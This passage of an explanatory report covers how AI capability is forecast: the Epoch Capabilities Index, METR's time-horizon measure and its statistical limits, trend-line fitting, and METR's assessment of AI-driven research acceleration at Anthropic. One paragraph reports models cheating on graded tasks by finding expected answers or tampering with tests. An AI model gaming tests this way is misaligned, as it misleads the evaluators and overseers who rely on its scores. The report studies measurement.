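The main argument for the index is that independent errors partly cancel, as they do in the overall score on a large benchmark. With a slope of 0.1, an error of five percentage points in a score near 50% moves the capability estimate by about 2 points, but averaging the estimates from 16 such scores cuts the typical error to about half a point.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index is more informative than the individual benchmarks by using it to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Six benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 97%. But each of the six had at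 most 13 models, about half as many as the index, and high figures are more likely to occur by chance with so few models.

This is good evidence that the index captures something broader than a typical benchmark. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the test provides little evidence about skills outside the areas where the index is already strongest. Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove errors they share. If developers as a whole get better at training for benchmarks each year, the index will rise faster than real ability, however many benchmarks it includes. A forecaster can look for this by refitting the index without one group of benchmarks at a time, such as all the programming ones, and checking whether the yearly gain changes.

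### What an index point means

Epoch AI describes individual ECI values as meaningless on their own; only the differences between them are meaningful. In theory, a 10-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but its effect on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark. If a model scores 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, 10 more points would raise its expected score to 69% on WeirdML and 89% on ARC-AGI. These scores don't measure how much more work the model could do for someone, so forecasters who want to predict that have to convert index points into another measure, such as METR's time horizon.

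## Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model completes

METR measures a model's capability by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The time horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model runs, so a model may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

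### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The method has five steps.

1. METR pays people with relevant skills to attempt each task and times them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. The original set had 170 tasks, ranging from software questions that take a few seconds to machine-learning projects that take a working day or more. Timing them took more than 800 attempts and about 2,500 hours.
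2. The model attempts each task several times, using a harness that lets it run commands and edit files. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

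The curve in the third step can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for models. METR's announcement of the work (2025) reports that models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours.

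The slope β also sets the ratio between the two published horizons. Setting the success rate to 80% gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a first published 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so β is about 0.58. With that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. With a β of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

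GPT-5, released three months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes on the same tasks (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong), so its β was about 0.81. The table shows the success rates that the two fitted curves imply.

| Human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 23% |

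Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only 8% longer. On short tasks the two models were about equally reliable. Whether someone reported a large advance or almost none would have depended on which horizon they followed.

The bottom row may be unreliable because very few of the tasks were that long. The curve gives a success rate for a 40-hour task even if the model has never attempted one.

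### The record from 2025 to mid-2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and they thought the pace might have increased in 2024.

By the end of that year, the task set was running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR re-measured the main models and attributed most of the changes in their horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A change in the testing software had a relatively small effect.

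In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It explained the correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The last column below shows rounded values from shortly after the correction, taken from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction |
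|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 min | 60 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 14 h 30 min | 12 h |

The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, which widened the gap between them and made the measured growth faster. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. Its horizon was about 27 times as long on the original tasks, or a doubling every 6.1 months. On the new tasks it was about 61 times as long before the correction, or a doubling every 4.9 months. Costa's audit found the same kind of widening when he compared the two versions.

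METR's own fits to the new tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. METR made all three fits before the March correction, which lowered the newest models' horizons and so would tend to lengthen the most recent doubling time.

The next leader was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR gave only a lower limit because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours.

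METR has limited capacity, so it measures some models long after release and skips others. These omissions can make it unclear when the longest time horizon of any model actually increased.

### Why estimates become unstable at the top

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. A very capable model fails few of the tasks, so those few largely determine the estimate.

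Suppose a set has 14 tasks of about 16 hours each, and a model with Opus 4.5's slope solves seven of them. Its estimated horizon is 16 hours. If it had solved one more, the estimate would be 26 hours. The standard error of a 50% success rate on 14 tasks is 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%, which puts the horizon between about 2 and 117 hours. With 31 tasks, the range narrows to about 5 to 56 hours. If a model solved every task, its estimated horizon would have no upper limit, since any sufficiently long horizon would fit the results.

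METR's fits also use the shorter tasks. These help mostly with the lower limit, because success on them rules out a short horizon, but they provide little evidence about where a strong model starts to fail. The published intervals therefore extend much further above the estimates than below them. Opus 4.5's first estimate had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, over four times the estimate, which METR attributed to limited data. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

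Cheating adds an error that more tasks would not remove. Because a program marks the attempts, a model can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the test. METR then has to decide how to count those attempts. Suppose that on eight-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 60% if it counts cheating as success. With Opus 4.5's slope, these rates give horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours.

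None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting it as success gives credit for work that nobody would accept. Discarding the attempts requires assuming that the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on this choice, and METR did not consider them robust.

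When suitable tasks run out, forecasters can estimate a horizon from a capability index instead. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion comes from models whose horizons METR could measure, so applying it to stronger models assumes that the relation still holds.

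### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks, noting that those behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results of an expanded task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues combined human timing with difficulty estimates because timing people on every task would be very expensive. If three people each spent 40 hours on each of 31 tasks, the timing would take 3,720 hours, about one and a half times the total for the original set, and some attempts would fail. Estimates are cheaper, but an error in a task's estimated length directly shifts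 the measured horizon of any model that succeeds on about half of such tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The earlier measurements give a similar pace. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 3.3 times between the releases of Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, which implies a doubling about every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two values come from different task sets and the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide.

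METR also gave models tasks that require judgment and where success is hard to define. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

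Models made some progress on these tasks. METR rated the evaluation designs of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", and those of models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". But these ratings can't be converted into hours, and two kinds of task are a small sample of work that needs judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

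One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work. Developers cannot automatically grade a choice of research direction, whose value may take months to become clear. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and other tasks have no established growth rate.

### How much a time horizon says about real work

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly for statistical reasons. The 50% horizon lies in the middle of the curve, where the data determine it best, while the horizon for a very high success rate has to be read off the flat end. Opus 4.5's curve implies a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but the 99% figure is almost meaningless because a handful of faulty tasks would keep any model below 99%. Critics call 50% a low bar, since few employers would accept a worker who failed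 half the time.

The 80% horizon is a reasonable compromise, and METR has found that it grows at a similar rate to the 50% horizon over the long run. The two can still diverge from one model to the next, as they did with Opus 4.5. A model with a 50% success rate might succeed on half of its attempts at every task, or always succeed on half the tasks and never on the others. Both give the same horizon, but trying again helps only in the first case, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably fix a failure.

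**Software tasks.** Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the horizons don't directly apply to other jobs. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other benchmarks, often with rougher estimates of human time. In mathematics, science questions and programming contests, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace, so the growth rate generalizes to other fields better than the horizon itself.

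Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived for us to learn much from them about real work. He draws partly on Kwa and colleagues' own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. In an office, by contrast, a project may depend on colleagues, its goals may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

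Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, which is evidence that the trend is not confined to the tidiest problems. However, none of the tasks scored above 8, and Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so the test did not cover the kind of work Witkin has in mind. The results on judgment tasks support his side, as does OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which found that the company's agents completed only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

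METR times skilled people who usually haven't seen the code or the problem before. Someone who works on that code every day would be much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on tasks from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 4 hours 49 minutes might take a maintainer between 16 minutes and an hour.

METR says a horizon should be read as the working time of a capable person with little background, such as a new employee or a contractor. The models' success rates on these tasks matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The horizon is therefore a fair measure of difficulty for a model that also starts without background, but a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's day the model could take over.

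Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group, many of them from its own circles. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times could affect the results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may rest on very few successful attempts, or on an estimate if nobody succeeded. Including this uncertainty widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. If every measured time were too long, or every one too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

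METR's averages also leave out people who tried and failed. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR would record four hours, though a typical person needs longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles the length of every task also doubles every model's horizon, leaving the ratios between horizons unchanged. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, a doubling every four months, but METR timed the longest tasks with people who were twice as fast as those who did the short ones. The people who did the short tasks would have taken twice as long on the longest ones, so by their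 times the second horizon would be 16 hours and the doubling time three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, a tenfold increase in time might not mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve in place of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range it was close to METR's straight line. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

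Leading models passed through the flat region between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. Part of that tenfold gain probably comes from the scale more than from better models. Later gains came on the steeper part, where each doubling requires a larger improvement, so the correction makes progress since then look more impressive relative to earlier progress. Fithian recommends publishing the horizons together with plots of how well human time tracks difficulty, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

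## Choosing a trend line and testing whether progress has sped up

Forecasting from a series of measurements requires choosing a trend line, and this choice can matter more than the measurements. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, a year of growth at METR's January 2026 rate for models since 2019 gives about 44 hours, while the rate for models since 2024 gives about 205 hours.

### What each shape assumes

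Let y be a capability index or the logarithm of a time horizon, and t the date. The simplest trend is a straight line, y = a + b·t, which for a time horizon means exponential growth. Extending the line assumes that compute, money and research effort will keep growing steadily, and that each further increase will help as much as the last.

A line with a break has a different slope after some date t₀:

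y = a + b·t + c·max(t − t₀, 0)

The speed-up is the ratio of the new slope to the old, (b + c)/b. A forecaster who draws this line should be able to name what changed at t₀, because the cause determines how long the new slope can last. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast that followed METR's January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It linked the faster pace to the scaling of reinforcement learning and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute budgets and developers could no longer increase it much faster than their total compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when growth was still about tenfold a year.

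Growth can also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 39 months instead of 60, and the formula reaches infinity at month 60. No real quantity can become infinite, so such a curve can only hold for a while. One possible cause of this growth is AI that speeds up AI research. Todd reports another argument in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a model which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A reader of his post objected that junior programmers who master tasks of a few weeks are still far from able to lead a project that takes years.

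Fitting an S-curve means assuming a ceiling. The table compares a time horizon that doubles every six months with one that starts at the same pace but has a ceiling of 20 hours.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 min | 5 min |
| 1 | 20 min | 20 min |
| 2 | 80 min | 75 min |
| 3 | 5.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 | 85 hours | 16 hours |

Even in year 3 the gap is much smaller than the error in METR's recent estimates. A logistic curve is half the value of the matching exponential only when it is halfway to its ceiling. By the time noisy data can distinguish the two curves, much of the growth may be over, and earlier data provide almost no information about the ceiling's height.

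### How to compare the shapes

As with loss curves, forecasters should test each shape on data left out of the fit. In *expanding-window cross-validation*, they fit each shape to the data up to some date, measure its error on the later points, then add the next point to the fit and repeat.

Suppose an index stands at 120, 123, 126, 129, 136 and 143 in six successive half-years. A straight line through the first four points predicts 132 for the fifth, which is 4 too low. A straight line fitted to the first five predicts about 138 for the sixth, which is about 5 too low. A line that changes slope at the fourth point and passes through the fifth predicts the sixth exactly. But nobody could have fitted that change before the fifth point arrived, so only one successful prediction supports it.

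The start date matters for a similar reason. A forecaster who picks the date where the slope of the data seems to change and then tests for a change there will find one too easily, because random noise also produces bends. It is safer to choose the date from outside knowledge, such as when the first reasoning model was released, or to repeat the test with several start dates.

Forecasters must also decide which models to include. A fit to all models mixes the leading ones with small, cheap ones, so the line can flatten just because companies release more small models. Fitting only the models that set records avoids this but favours lucky measurements. If five models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be 2.3 points too high. With twenty such models it will on average be 3.7 points too high, so the record can rise by 1.4 points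 without any real progress.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI applied these methods to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index from the coding test WeirdML. It compared eight curves. Three used straight lines, either a single line, a line with at most one break, or separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five could bend upwards, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

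The researchers started each test with enough data to give every curve at least four or five points. Before seeing the results, they chose the average error over the next six months as their main measure. They prepared the data in four ways. One used models that set records, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, one of them by drawing straight lines between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. To test how stable the rankings were, the researchers dropped single observations or blocks of days and checked whether a different curve came out best.

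Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however the researchers prepared the data. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study supports a speed-up in 2024 but doesn't establish whether the pace has been constant since then.

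A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML. The three positive results are not fully independent, since FrontierMath problems count towards both the general index and the mathematics one. The unevenness that Fithian found in the time horizon's scale can also produce part of a bend in its trend. The cause of any speed-up is hard to isolate, because within a few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models use more compute on each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. None of the eight curves levels off, so the study did not test the S-curve.

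### The argument that growth has passed its midpoint

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Its *inflection point*, where growth stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve but placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

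That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 10 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon adds only 25, even though that prediction is off by a factor of two. A few recent models therefore determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different errors and that they tested their curve on the same data they used to fit it.

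A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling. A curve with that midpoint that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes levels off at about three and a half hours. That particular S-curve has failed as a forecast, because Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in their data, had a first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours.

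Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for a slowdown. It treats capability as a product of two factors:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

*Base* is the strength of the underlying model, and *reasoning* is what reasoning training adds, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over time. As one factor levels off, another can keep the product growing roughly exponentially, but this ends when no new factor arrives. On this view, anyone who extends the exponential is assuming further breakthroughs. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

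Ge and colleagues also prove that a simpler product of S-curves, with evenly spaced midpoints, grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. Each S-curve's percentage growth rate falls over time, so the product's rate can only fall too, and this version can't produce the speed-up of 2024. The fitted model can produce it because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears.

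If the estimated midpoint for reasoning were right, growth should have slowed noticeably by late 2026, but METR's November measurements show no slowdown. Ge and colleagues say they were not offering a rigorous forecast, however, and consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their more modest claim, that the data up to 2025 could not rule out a plateau, is consistent with the table above.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

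Outsiders usually test for acceleration with released models, but METR staff worked with internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's list of what Anthropic shared, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

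In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

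The main public result comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and puts the new slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. METR also considered the redacted evidence and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff held this view, though some disagreement remained.

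Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

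Unreleased models show progress earlier than public releases do, but not all of them are independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points in score, and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. Adding them gives little more information about the slope. When a graph mixes released and unreleased models, dating them inconsistently can also distort the slope. If two models come out a year apart and differ by 25 points, the slope is 25 points a year. Dating only the newer one by the end of its training, two months before release, would raise the slope to 30.

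A ratio of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that review or see the redacted material. The index alone can't show whether progress has doubled in speed, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two.

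### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae reports that the estimated share is about 80%, with high uncertainty. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. METR also reports that AI has so far helped mainly as an assistant to researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions.

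Cotra works out how much faster researchers would have to work for this to be true. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each used to provide half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Research also needs compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers would find the easier ideas sooner, and the remaining ones take more work.

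In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff probably exaggerated in earlier polls. They reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, while Todd cites an outside estimate of about 1.6-fold from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If staff still exaggerate by the same factor, the true gain is now about 4.8-fold. In Cotra's simple model, a gain of that size would make overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI could then explain much, but perhaps not all, of the measured speed-up.

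The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause. The slope changes in October 2025, when AI was helping researchers much less than it does now. When Mythos appeared in spring 2026, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, in a passage that *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI explains most of the acceleration today. If that is right, a single straight line since October 2025 covers two periods with different causes, and its slope doesn't measure AI's effect.

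### Other explanations for the steeper line

The gain could instead be a one-off jump. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of compute to train Mythos, bringing forward gains that it could not repeat. A reader commenting on the *Mythos* post made a similar argument, noting that the smaller Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend. A year's progress at the old slope of 15 points, plus a one-off jump of 14, would produce the same 29-point gain as a slope that had nearly doubled. The forecast gain for the following year would be 15 points if it was a jump and 29 if the pace has changed.

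METR's statement about compute doesn't rule this out by itself, since total training compute could grow steadily while one model gets a larger share. The later models are better evidence. thezvi accepts that a step at Mythos with no other change could fit the public models alone, but argues that it can't fit the unreleased ones. dprkay found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well, which is still a speed-up, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

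Anthropic may also have been catching up with other developers. Todd points out that it used to lag on the Epoch index, and METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high. A low starting rate inflates the speed-up ratio. If 18 points a year would have been a normal pace for a leading developer, 29 is a speed-up of 1.6 times. Catching up would also raise Anthropic's slope without raising the industry's. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest score among public models on the Epoch index rose at about 15 points a year, close to its pace since late 2024. This only partly supports the catching-up explanation, because Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks, which Todd thinks contain more programming and agent tasks, and the public scores leave out the unreleased models.

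More money could have helped by paying for staff, data and experiments, which a training-compute figure doesn't include. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in early 2026. METR had access to headcount data and still names non-AI factors as a possible source of overestimation. Outsiders can't check how METR weighed those factors because of the redactions.

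The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks, since AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers. Naam argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. That evidence comes from a different company, so it doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, but it is a reason not to extend the steeper line to research work in general. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

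Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks. New models will provide a more independent test. If Anthropic's next few models keep gaining about 29 points a year, it will be hard to argue that the speed-up was a one-off jump. If the Epoch index also steepens, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic was just catching up.

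## Choosing what counts as human level

To get a date from a trend line, a forecaster must choose a value for it to reach. For "human-level AI", that choice can move the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

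The table compares the main types of threshold.

| Threshold | Human comparison | What else the forecaster must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | people who took the same test | harness and number of attempts |
| Time horizon | the time a person needs for a task | required length and success rate |
| Indistinguishable text | what people write | length of the text and skill of the judge |
| Success on real work | staff who would otherwise do it | choice of tasks and how much help the model gets |

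### Human scores on a benchmark

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public before releasing them in 2025. Participants solved about 60% on average. The foundation still gives the human score as 100%, because it kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

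Both figures can describe the same people. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, and their successes are independent, about 99.8% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them.

The best score that the foundation verified rose from about 3% in spring 2025 to 54% in December (GPT-5.2 Pro) and about 85% in February 2026 (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think). By then the best system was far above the average person but still below the panel. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a forecaster who fits one can't use the panel's score as the threshold and has to choose a lower one, such as 95%.

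ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and scores players partly on how few moves they need compared with people. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while the best model at the time scored 0.5%. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

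The foundation got Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness it uses for every company's models, and treats that score as the one for comparing models. It got the 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Opus 5's score and Astra's standard score. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

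Either score is defensible. People remember their earlier moves, so a model without good memory tools is at a disadvantage that may have little to do with reasoning. But a harness built around one company's features makes it difficult to compare other models. A forecast should therefore specify the harness as well as the human score, because a change to the harness alone could move the trend across the threshold.

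### Average people, experts and teams

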